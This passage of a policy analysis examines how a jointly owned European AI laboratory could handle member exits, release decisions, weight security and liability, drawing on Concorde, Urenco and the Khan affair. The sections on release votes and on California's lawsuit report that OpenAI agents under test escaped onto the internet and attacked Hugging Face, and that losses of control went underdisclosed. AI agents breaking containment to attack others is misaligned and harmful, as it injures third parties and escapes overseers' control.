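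Economists disagree about when this formula applies. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued in the 1980s that a threat to leave should not affect the bargain if the member would be worse off outside. A member that already gets €500 million would not leave for €400 million, so its partner can ignore the threat. In their laboratory experiment, an outside option worth less than half the money at stake made little difference to the bargain. Nash's formula fits better when a member can use its alternative during the dispute. France could use Mistral's models throughout a two-year budget dispute, whereas a country with no developer of its own would have more reason to settle.

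A good alternative may also make a member care less about fixing the company. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman concluded that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers most likely to complain had switched, which left managers under little pressure. If the government with the best engineers has a good laboratory at home, its officials may likewise stop raising problems with the joint one.

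### Europe's other AI projects in 2026

EFAI's founders already support several alternatives. One is Germany's €125 million SPRIND programme, a tournament in three rounds over two years. Ten teams can receive up to €3 million each, then six teams up to €8 million and finally three teams up to €15.5 million, according to TechCentral.ie. Jano Costard, who leads SPRIND's challenges, said that competition was moving too fast to wait for others to enter the market. He also expected applications from across Europe, so the programme is not purely a German rival to EFAI.

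The European Commission, an EFAI partner, also has a separate project. In February 2026 it opened a contest for a European model with more than 400 billion weights, and in June it chose EUROPA, a consortium of the Italian firm Domyn and Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation (Petryszyn, 2026, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*). The planned model will have about 500 billion weights, work in all 24 official EU languages and be released as an open model in 2027. The prize includes up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for up to a year (葉, 2026, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*). Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said that Europe had the technical resources but needed more investment, and that European companies still had to be willing to use European systems.

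By far the largest sum is for industry. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that nineteen EU countries have launched a project to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI. It is an "important project of common European interest", a category under which the Commission lets governments subsidise their own firms for a shared purpose. Each government mostly pays companies in its own country, so the project needs much less agreement than a joint laboratory would, and a country can leave without jeopardising a shared model.

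Critics of this arrangement can point to the computing time that training requires. By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Domyn used 13 trillion tokens for a small model it released in October. If EUROPA used the same amount of text to train 500 billion weights, all of them active, it would need about 27 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, more than a quarter of EFAI's promised 100 million GPU-hours a year. A design that uses only some of the weights for each token would need much less, but the projects will still compete for computing time if they draw on the same public supercomputers. They will also compete for the few engineers who have supervised a run of this size.

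Pooling the money would not solve the problem of scale, though. SPRIND's programme spends about €62 million a year and EFAI's private partners have promised €160 million, which together would cover less than a tenth of the $2.8 billion the *Blueprint* projects for a leading training run in 2027. The €10 billion for industry would make a real difference, but most of the governments providing it want to help their manufacturers, and few would have given it to a laboratory abroad.

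Separate projects are most useful while nobody knows which method will work. If three laboratories try different approaches and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A single laboratory with three times the money would need a better than 49% chance of success to beat that. The advantage disappears if all three try the same thing or if each is too small to test its idea properly. EUROPA and OpenEuroLLM are both building open language models for many European languages, so each is only limited insurance against the other's failure. The Élysée text presents EFAI as going beyond large language models, so it overlaps less with either of them.

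It therefore makes sense to support many small research teams and then concentrate money on the few that succeed, as SPRIND plans to do. But if a successful method needs a very large training run, Germany might have to choose between giving its winner to a joint laboratory and paying for the run alone. It would find it harder to give away a stronger winner.

### Concorde's treaty had no way out

The founders could try to prevent departures by making them impossible or very expensive. Britain and France did this, perhaps without fully intending to, when they agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven short articles, which commit the two governments to share the work, spending and sales revenue equally and set up a committee of officials to supervise progress.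 No article mentions withdrawal or limits the cost.

In 1964, a new Labour government in London wanted to cancel Concorde to save money during an economic crisis. According to *A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002), it discovered that the agreement with France was a full international treaty, not a commercial contract, so a country that left might face heavy financial penalties. The government accepted that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing, and in January 1965 Britain told France that it would stay. The treaty has no penalty clause, although popular accounts often mention one. The danger was that France would go to the International Court of Justice, and nobody in London could know how much the court would award.

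The gaps in the Concorde treaty continued to cause problems. In January 1973 a British minister confirmed that it had no break clause and did not define how large a change would count as a redesign (Hansard, 1973). A year later another minister told Parliament that the treaty had no provision for one partner to continue alone (Hansard, 1974). Concorde entered service in 1976 with only two airlines, both state-owned, and the governments never recovered the development cost.

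Britain stayed in the Concorde project partly because it feared a lawsuit, but also because thousands of jobs depended on the aircraft and British governments still hoped that France would let Britain into the European Community. Even so, the case shows that a strict commitment can keep a partner paying for a project it no longer believes in. A looser agreement let Britain leave Airbus in 1969, and Airbus became more successful commercially than Concorde.

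The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has since made international law a little clearer. A country normally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In those cases, the country must give a year's notice. Founders who leave out an exit clause therefore get something close to the Concorde arrangement by default.

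### Unidata and Quaero broke up early

France ended Unidata, a joint venture of CII, Siemens and Philips, by finding a better partner for its own company, CII. *The European Enterprise as a “Fortress”* (Hilger, 2008) reports that Paris and Bonn had strongly backed the venture as a defence against American firms such as IBM. In 1975, however, the French government approved a merger between CII and Honeywell Bull, the Paris-based subsidiary of the American manufacturer Honeywell. Time reported this as France giving up on a home-grown computer industry, while Grosch's column that year, *Checkup Time III*, described it as CII buying control of Honeywell Bull. Both accounts were partly right, because French shareholders would hold the majority but much of the technology was American.

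Grosch listed Siemens's domination of Unidata among CII's difficulties and expected the merger to give CII more influence there. Nash's formula would have given the same prediction. But CII's new partner was one of the competitors Unidata was set up to resist, and Siemens and Philips ended the venture within months. Philips then gave up large computers, and Siemens later turned to Fujitsu of Japan for its biggest machines. A member can use an outside option to get better terms only if the other members would still be willing to work with that member. A government that brought an American AI company into its national laboratory would soon test that willingness, especially if engineers there could see the joint company's plans.

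Germany left Quaero, the Franco-German search engine project, in December 2006 because the partners disagreed about what to build. President Jacques Chirac had presented it as Europe's answer to Google less than a year earlier. According to the German broadcaster DW, the German participants wanted to concentrate on searching text and the French on images, sound and video. A German ministry spokesperson told the Guardian, "The French wanted a search engine. We wanted something ..." Germany started its own research programme, Theseus, and DW reported after the split that managers of both projects said they would keep meeting.

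Two German search experts approved of the split between Quaero and Theseus (Winkler, 2006, *Taking on Google*). One called it a division of labour, and both thought that separate projects could do better than a joint one. The European Commission later approved €120 million of German aid for Theseus and €99 million of French aid for Quaero. Neither project threatened Google, but there is no way to know whether a joint one would have. The separation was at least easy, because the partners had built little together. If the members of a jointly owned AI company discovered their differences after its first large training run, they would have more to divide.

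### Britain and Galileo's secure signal

A departing member can be shut out of parts of a project it helped to fund, as Britain was after the Brexit referendum. It had paid about £1.2 billion towards the Galileo navigation system, and British firms had built important parts of the satellites. Besides the signal that ordinary phones use, Galileo has an encrypted service for governments, which is harder to jam or fake. In 2018 the European Commission told Britain that its firms could no longer work on the secure parts of the system, under rules barring outsiders, which Britain had helped to write as a member.

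Britain could still have tried to negotiate access to the encrypted signal as a customer, but Theresa May's government would not let its armed forces depend on a system they could not inspect. At the end of November 2018 it gave up and announced plans for a British system, estimated to cost £3–5 billion. The government spent tens of millions of pounds on studies before dropping the plan in 2020. The EU gave Britain no refund and moved a backup security centre from the south of England to Spain.

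The EU could shut Britain out because it controlled the satellites and the encryption keys. Britain had helped to pay, but this gave it no right to keep using the service. An AI company could shut out a former member in the same way if it ran its model centrally, but not if it had given every member the weights.

### What a departing member can take with it

A member that leaves a shared AI company can keep using everything the partners have built so far, because it can take a copy of the model. A fast link between data centres could copy a model as large as the one EUROPA plans in about 80 seconds, and the other members would still have theirs. No earlier joint venture had a main product that could be copied like this. Germany, for example, could not take a working search engine with it when it left Quaero.

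A member that leaves can keep a copy of the current model, but it cannot copy the staff, the data centres or the next model. The best time to leave is therefore just after an important release. If V is the yearly value of a new model to a member, W is the value of last year's model and p is the annual payment, a member gains V − p by staying and W by leaving with a copy. It will stay only if V − p is greater than W. If a new model is worth €370 million and the payment is €250 million, the member gains €120 million by staying, so it will stay if the old model is worth €100 million and leave if it is worth €150 million. If a free model is better than the old copy, W is the value of the free model instead.

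Rapid AI progress helps hold such a company together as long as the company keeps up, because copies of its old models quickly lose their value. If its new model is barely better than the last one, members have little reason to pay again.

The founders could make it harder for members to leave by keeping the weights on the company's own computers, but this would defeat much of the purpose of joint ownership. The *Blueprint* argues for joint ownership partly because a foreign supplier can cut off access. Requiring departing members to delete the weights would be no better, because inspectors who watch officials erase a disk cannot establish that nobody made another copy.

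Engineers who return home also take know-how with them. They will remember which experiments failed, which can save a national laboratory months of work. The company can protect its code and documents by contract, but stopping engineers from going home would be unwise, because one reason for a government to join is to get trained people back.

### Terms to settle before anyone pays

EFAI's planned legal form, the EDIC, leaves most of these questions to the founders. The law requires the statutes to contain a procedure for changes in membership, the members' duty to contribute, and rules on who owns infrastructure and intellectual property, but it does not set the content of those rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). Four of the seven founders could leave without taking EFAI below the legal minimum of three member states.

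The notice period is the easiest exit term to copy from other organisations. The *Statutes of the CLARIN ERIC*, which govern a European research consortium for language data, bar members from leaving in their first five years unless they joined for a shorter period. After that, a country must give 12 months' notice and meet its obligations before leaving. A similar rule would cover the whole five years of EFAI's pledges. Some research consortia also let a member leave early if the others vote to raise its contribution. An AI company would probably raise contributions often, so its founders should allow early departures only when an increase exceeds the schedule agreed at the start.

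Unpaid pledges need more precise wording than they have in the launch announcement. The Élysée text calls the private €800 million an "initial seed commitment" from partners including AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns Lidl. It says only that the participating countries "are also planning" to provide computing time. If the seven shared the 100 million hours equally, each would owe about 14 million a year, worth $21 million at $1.50 an hour. A country that left three years early would withdraw computing worth $64 million. EDIC law limits members' liability for the consortium's debts to their contributions unless the statutes set a higher figure. The founders should therefore state that a departing member still owes its promised hours or their price in cash.

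A fair exit charge would equal the loss the departure causes the other members. If leaving would cost its partners €120 million, a member that saved €200 million by leaving could pay the charge and still gain, while one that saved only €80 million would stay. Such a charge avoids Concorde's unlimited risk, but the members would need to set a simple formula in advance, because they would not agree on the true loss during a quarrel.

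The Linguistic Data Consortium, an American organisation that collects language data for researchers, gives members perpetual rights to data acquired during their years of membership, according to its *Members* page. An AI company could likewise let a former member keep every model released while it was paying, under the same limits on publication and military use. If a training run began before the member left and finished afterwards, the member could receive that model if it paid its full share of the run. It would have to buy later versions at the commercial price, so the remaining members would still have something to withhold.

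The members should not divide a model as they would ordinary property. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, all founders of EFAI, also belong to an EDIC for open digital tools. If they close it, they will divide what remains after its debts in proportion to their accumulated contributions or pass it to a successor, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025). Dividing by contribution works for money and computers, but there is no point in giving a country 10% of a model when every member can have a complete copy.

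A departing member may want the data it shared back. The company can delete Polish medical texts from its disks, for example, but it has no reliable way to remove their influence from a model it has already trained on them. Each member could license its data permanently for models already trained on it and keep the right to withdraw it from future training. Without such a license, a single departure might make the current model unusable for everyone.

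The host country's departure would be the most dangerous. An EDIC's official seat must be in a member state that contributes, so the consortium would have to move it, with the Commission's approval. Moving the seat would still be much easier than moving a data centre. To protect themselves, the other members could have the company own the chips, sign a long lease that stays valid if the host leaves, and require at least two years' notice from the host. They could also keep a current copy of the weights, code and training data in a second country. Electricity and permits would still depend on the host government, so the members should probably put the largest site in the country least likely to leave, even if another offers cheaper power.

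## Who answers for a dangerous or stolen model?

A second copy of the weights protects the members if the host country leaves, but it also gives thieves another target. Joint ownership gives several governments a reason to check that what the company is building is safe, but each can rely on the others to do the checking.

### Different limits and skipped checks

A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. In biology, knowledge that speeds up work on a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon. The members would have to agree on how much of these abilities to release.

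Suppose seven governments own the company, and it measures how often its model breaks into realistic test networks. The strictest government would refuse to release a model that succeeded more than 10% of the time, the next strictest 20%, and so on up to 70%. If any member can block a release, the limit is 10%, and if a majority decides, it is 40%. An independent board would apply whatever limit the founders had written into its mandate.

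Members may also test models too little. A thorough test needs specialists, weeks of work and a lot of computing time. A Dutch agency that knows its French and German counterparts are testing a model has good reason to spend its budget on something else, and the French and German agencies can reason the same way.

### Three rules for approving a release

The choice of rule determines which mistakes the company will make. Suppose each of seven members has a 70% chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless one. An expert board with better tests would stop 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones.

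| Who decides | Dangerous model released | Harmless model withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can block; each runs its own tests | 0.02% | 52% |
| A majority; each member runs its own tests | 13% | 0.3% |
| Either rule, if all members rely on one member's test | 30% | 10% |
| Independent board | 10% | 10% |

A veto almost eliminates harmful releases but holds back more than half of the useful models, while majority voting does the reverse. If one candidate model in twenty is dangerous, the veto is the better rule only when a harmful release does more than about 78 times as much damage as withholding a harmless model. That may well be true of a model that could help with a biological weapon, but probably not of an improved translation service. The founders could therefore let a majority approve ordinary releases and require unanimous consent for models above an agreed danger threshold.

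Skipped checks do more damage than a badly chosen voting rule. When all seven members rely on the same test, they are either all correct or all wrong, so the voting rule makes no difference. A well-staffed board improves on that, but the members then all miss whatever the board misses. Boards also tend towards caution, because the public blames them for a disaster and rarely notices a useful product they delayed. Critics have made this complaint about the American drug regulator for decades.

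A vote on release can also come too late, because a model can do harm while it is still being tested. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whoever runs the tests must be able to stop them at once, without consulting seven governments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators should assess risks before a large training run starts as well as before release.

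### Urenco's joint committee

Urenco is the closest precedent for a commercial company that several states own and whose technology could do enormous harm. It enriches uranium by repeatedly spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which separates out the heavier atoms and raises the share of lighter ones. A little enrichment makes fuel for power stations, and much more makes material for bombs.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed their treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo in March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. The text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). The three countries take part as equals, and the company may not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. A board of directors runs the business, and a Joint Committee with one representative from each government oversees it. The committee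 must decide unanimously. It rules on secrecy, exports, licences, the location of major plants and any transfer of information outside the three countries, and the company must obey its directives.

Each government protected secret material under its own rules, which had to meet an agreed minimum, and named an agency to enforce them. A government that reasonably suspected a leak from the joint work had to inform the committee "without delay", but only the country where the leak occurred could investigate and prosecute. Britain and Germany therefore depended on the Dutch to prevent a theft in the Netherlands and to tell them if one occurred.

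### How Khan obtained the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 at FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco. *Part 1* (2021), the first in a series of articles on the affair, summarises a British government file about what followed. According to one passage in the file, Khan was cleared only for the lowest grade of secrets and received higher ones through a misunderstanding. According to another, he was cleared for secret work, but a security officer did not tell the joint committee, which had to approve anyone from a fourth country. On either account, Britain and Germany had no chance to object.

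Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. Staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad, and FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. He also asked colleagues to photograph drawings. After concerns arose in 1975, he lost access to the centrifuge work, and he returned to Pakistan at the end of that year. He then wrote to former colleagues for more information, and Pakistan ordered 6,200 steel tubes that were probably for centrifuges.

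The partners learned of this very late. In January 1980 the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had known of the breach for four years before telling Britain. She replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). A month earlier another MP had told the Commons that Urenco had never employed Khan and that the Dutch authorities were to blame (Hansard, 1979). He was right that Urenco had not employed Khan, but that did not help Britain and Germany, whose secrets had also been lost.

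The Dutch parliament discussed an adapted version of the report in 1980. The ministries published the original only in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*. The public version left out the secret version's statement that Khan had obtained parts of the very advanced 4M centrifuge technology, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence, but the verdict was overturned on appeal. The Dutch may also have faced pressure from outside the venture. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group opposed to the arms trade, cites a New York Times report that the CIA twice kept the Dutch from arresting Khan so it could watch Pakistan's programme.

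Pakistan built its bomb with centrifuges, and the technology later reached Iran and Libya. *Part 1* finds no sign in the file that Khan took the job to steal. India's 1974 nuclear test may have changed his mind, and nobody reviewed his access afterwards.

exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how two former experts from MAN, a German contractor that made centrifuges for Urenco, supplied centrifuge drawings to Saddam Hussein's government. A German court convicted one of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason in 1999. Almost every document was unclassified or had the lowest secrecy marking, so the prosecutors had to argue that the collection was far more sensitive than the individual documents. An AI company would have the same difficulty with its engineers' notes, which may each look harmless but together explain how to train the model.

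### What the owners changed

In February 1980 Thatcher told Parliament that the three countries were improving security throughout the collaboration (Hansard, 1980), but the improvements did not prevent the leak to Iraq later in the decade. She had already rejected moving the enrichment plant out of the Netherlands as not "appropriate or feasible" (Hansard, 1980). Once the partners had built the plant, they could no longer credibly threaten to take it away from a careless host.

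Stronger controls came gradually. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) explain in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that by the mid-1990s the three governments shared a system for protecting data, supported by their counterintelligence services. A 2005 treaty brought in France and allowed Urenco to put its centrifuge technology into a separate company, half owned by the French nuclear industry. Urenco now runs its plants largely as "black boxes", without access to the technology inside the centrifuges. A committee of the four governments oversees the secrets, and shareholders have no seat on it.

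The most cautious member has gained influence under these rules. When the owners considered selling Urenco in 2013, the Dutch government wanted the right to dismiss directors who created security risks, even though this could put off buyers. Hibbs and Rengifo trace Dutch caution to the Khan affair. Despite the controls, Urenco had nearly 30% of the world enrichment market by the end of 2012.

### Protecting weights in several countries

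A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so strong security at most sites cannot make up for weak security at one. Suppose seven sites hold the model. Six each have a 1% chance of theft per year, and the seventh has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁶, or about 15%. Eliminating the risk at the six safer sites would reduce this only to 10%. Cutting the seventh site's risk to 2% would reduce it to about 8%, probably at much lower cost.

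Joint ownership could raise security through common minimum standards, because a country that protected its own laboratory badly would have to meet its partners' requirements before it received the weights. The Almelo treaty also had minimum standards, but it had no inspectors of its own to check whether a Dutch contractor met them. An AI company would need a joint team that could visit every site without notice, including those of cloud firms, maintenance contractors and universities.

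Stolen model weights can be used sooner than stolen centrifuge drawings, because the thief needs only enough chips to run the model. Pakistan had the drawings but still had to buy special steel, build thousands of machines and learn to run them, which gave other governments years to interfere. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Defending against a leading state's spies is harder still. CFG expects the planned European laboratory to be a "lucrative target for espionage and theft".

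One compromise would be to follow the example of Urenco's black boxes. The company could keep readable weights at one or two sites and either let members use the model through an interface or send them encrypted copies that only approved chips can open. Researchers have repeatedly defeated such encryption when they had physical access to the machines, so it would only slow a determined government. Members that joined so that nobody could cut off their access might also reject a copy they could not fully control. EFAI would have to decide whether a model moves between national computing centres or stays in one. If it intends to publish the weights, theft matters only until publication, and the safety check beforehand matters far more.

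### Whom could a victim sue?

If a joint company worth €1 billion caused €5 billion of damage, limited liability would normally protect its shareholders from paying the rest. It can be just as hard to make the governments behind a treaty organisation pay. The International Tin Council, through which more than twenty governments tried to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 and owed banks and metal dealers hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the creditors could not collect from the member states. The governments later paid £182.5 million to settle the claims.

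Jam v. International Finance Corporation is the leading American case on the immunity of treaty organisations. Farmers and fishermen in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm, which had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station. They said the plant had ruined their water and fishing grounds. In February 2019 the US Supreme Court decided by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, against which American law allows some lawsuits over commercial activity. The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that the case was mainly about conduct in India and so did not fall under the commercial exception.

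By this reasoning, a treaty-based laboratory could probably face an American lawsuit over a service it sold to American customers. Its claim to immunity would be stronger if an experimental model escaped from a data centre in Finland. The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in Waite and Kennedy v. Germany (1999), accepting the European Space Agency's immunity partly because the complainants had another reasonable way to pursue their claims. Founders who choose a treaty organisation could waive its immunity for harm to outsiders, or set up a tribunal to hear their claims.

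EFAI is planned as an EDIC, not a treaty organisation of this kind. An EDIC has its own legal personality but no general immunity, so victims should be able to sue it. They would find it much harder to get compensation from the seven states, whose liability is normally limited to their contributions.

Nuclear law offers a way to fill that gap. Under the Paris and Brussels conventions, the operator of a power station must carry insurance and pay for an accident even if it was not at fault. If the damage exceeds the insured amount, the country where the plant stands pays a further share, and then all the participating states contribute. An AI company's owners could adopt the same order of payment. Victims would know whom to sue, and a host state that paid before its partners would have a reason to supervise the site properly.

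### What California wants from OpenAI

A private developer already faces courts and prosecutors that its owners do not control. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI discovered the problem only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means endangering rights the whole community shares.

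California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and to make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the two defendants would owe only about $400,000 in penalties, so the order to change its practices would probably matter more.

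No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

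California sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, while Urenco's British and German partners waited about four years to hear about Khan. The comparison favours California, because Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, whereas copying drawings leaves no trace. But a prosecutor who owns no part of the developer has less reason to keep quiet. The lawsuit names OpenAI's non-profit foundation as well as its business, so non-profit status would not protect a laboratory like EFAI from a similar case.

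### What the AI Act would require

The EU's AI Act would treat a jointly owned developer much like any other. The Act places duties on the "provider", the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a public body can be a provider. The owners therefore could not argue over which of them was responsible for the paperwork. A three-month training run on 8,000 H100 chips at 40% of their top speed would take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The company would then face the stricter duties and have to notify the Commission within two weeks.

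Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice also promise to name the people inside the organisation responsible for each risk, and to report a theft of weights within five days. That deadline is more precise than the Almelo treaty's "without delay", and the report goes to the Commission, not just to the other owners.

The Act does not cover AI that governments use only for defence or national security, so a member's military version of the common model could escape the checks that apply to the civilian one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a national entity that adapts the common model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most national versions would fall below that threshold, and the joint company would remain responsible for the base model but have little control over the members'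 changes to it. Supervision might also begin only at release, so a new laboratory whose unreleased model attacked another company might argue that the Act did not yet apply.

The Act does not compensate victims. The EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, but from 9 December 2026 member states must apply a directive that makes manufacturers of defective software liable for deaths, injuries and certain property damage. Victims will not have to prove negligence. The directive protects individuals, not businesses, and exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sold access to its model would be covered, but a non-profit laboratory that released its model openly might not be.

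### Would several owners make AI safer?

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership between states would distribute power over AI instead of concentrating it. They also argue that its commitment to responsible development would attract researchers who distrust secretive companies, so rival laboratories would have to improve their practices to keep their staff. CFG adds that a non-profit would not face the commercial pressure to "release or perish". Belfield claims that a joint project of the United States and its allies could be safer, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state.

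Urenco partly supports the idea that shared ownership limits abuse. Its owners have kept it to civilian enrichment for more than fifty years, and no government can change the rules alone. One expert told Hibbs and Rengifo that if a shareholder tried to influence a security decision in its own favour, "the Netherlands would say no". But this restraint depends on the members being unable to use the technology separately. If every AI member held a working copy of the weights, a government could use the model to spy on its citizens without asking its partners. Shared ownership limits abuse only if the company runs the model centrally or controls what each copy can do.

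The argument against comes from research on technological races. In "Racing to the Precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and found that additional teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational laboratory that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI. In their view, safety depends on exclusivity as well as joint ownership. Belfield's project would also eventually absorb its rivals. A company founded by middle powers would instead add another laboratory to the existing American and Chinese ones.

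In a hypothetical case where five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. Adding a sixth developer with a 1% chance raises it to 10.5%. The newcomer lowers the overall risk only if its example or its competition for staff reduces each rival's chance from 2% to below about 1.8%. Supporters would have to show that a public laboratory would bring about this modest improvement, and there is no direct evidence for that yet.

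A small developer probably would not speed up the race much either. A European laboratory with €160 million a year in private money gives OpenAI little reason to cut corners. The greater danger is that EFAI finds a much better method and publishes it, since less careful developers with far more chips could use it at once. EFAI could prevent this by delaying publication of some methods until it had studied the risks, but founders that joined for open science might see the delay as a breach of the agreement.

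## Could it get the chips, money and staff to compete?

If EFAI is too small to make OpenAI cut corners, it may also be too small to compete with it. EFAI would have 100 million GPU-hours of computing time a year. If it spent all of them on one training run, using H100 chips at 40% of their top speed, the run would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. EFAI would need three and a half years of computing time to match that, and Grok 4 will be almost two years old when EFAI opens.

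Private clusters are far larger. In October 2025 Amazon opened one for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Each does roughly two-thirds of the training arithmetic of an H100, so the cluster had nearly 30 times EFAI's planned capacity more than a year before EFAI's launch. That month Anthropic also agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. EFAI's 11,400 chips would draw about 16 megawatts, including cooling, which is roughly a sixtieth as much.

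### The *Blueprint*'s forecasts a year later

Abecassis and colleagues based their cost forecast on past trends. They started with Grok 4's estimated training cost of $480 million, which covers hardware and electricity but not salaries, and multiplied it by 2.4 for each later year. That gave $1.1 billion for the leading training run of 2026. Outsiders can't check this figure, because the leading companies don't publish what their runs cost. The *Blueprint* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

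The hardware forecast, which put the leading cluster of 2026 at $5.7 billion, looks much too low. In May 2025 the Financial Times had already reported that Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips for a single OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, due to be complete by mid-2026. Even if only a quarter of those chips were running on time, they would have cost about $10 billion, nearly twice the forecast.

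A competitor also has to pay for more than a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. At $1.50 an hour, EFAI's computing time would be worth 3% of that sum. The *Blueprint*'s cost projections are therefore best read as a low estimate of what it costs to stay at the frontier.

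Abecassis and colleagues expected Europe to have five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the sites should now start operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

### The €30 billion for gigafactories

When the EU opened its call for gigafactories in July 2026, headlines put the funding at €5 billion (Loupia, 2026, *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*), $11.4 billion, or €10 billion (McNeil), and €30 billion (E&E News). The €5 billion is the EU's own share, the €10 billion adds the member states' share, and the €30 billion also includes private investment that the Commission hopes to attract. Open Future explains how much of the public money is firm.

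| Part of the €30 billion | Amount | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU money from the budget that ends in 2027 | €1 billion | Committed |
| Member states' share of the first phase | At least €1 billion | Must match the EU's share; some states still finding the money |
| EU money for the expansion | €4 billion | Depends on the next EU budget |
| Member states' share of the expansion | About €4 billion | Depends on the same expansion |
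| Private investment | €20 billion | Hoped for |

About €2 billion, or 7% of the total, is firm or nearly so. The EU and the states promise to use that money to buy computing time once a site is running, so private investors have to pay the full cost of building and equipping it first. The EU's promise may not exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, or €680 million for €4 billion of equipment.

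The sites will need other customers too. Open Future found that the tender lets bidders count large American cloud firms as "anchor customers", whose services may fall outside the rules on sovereignty. This makes the sites easier to finance, but if a laboratory wanted 50,000 chips for three months, Microsoft might already have reserved them.

No bidder has won a site yet. The first deadline was 12 November (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026). In late October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). The lack of bids by then is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies usually submit large bids at the last moment. It is more worrying that on 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the two groups of sites again, to 4 February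 2027, to give governments time to commit funding (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

The national contributions are small compared with the cost of a gigafactory site, which the Commission puts at €4–5 billion or more. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports that France plans to give €100 million. Together with an equal sum from the EU, that would cover 4–5% of a €4–5 billion site. Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reports that Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for the first phase but still had no agreement on a gigafactory in late October.

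In the bid that Stan describes, Nokia, Telia and three other firms want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden into one gigafactory. Each country would get a data centre, which avoids a quarrel over location. The arrangement should work well for serving users, but it suits a large pre-training run less well.

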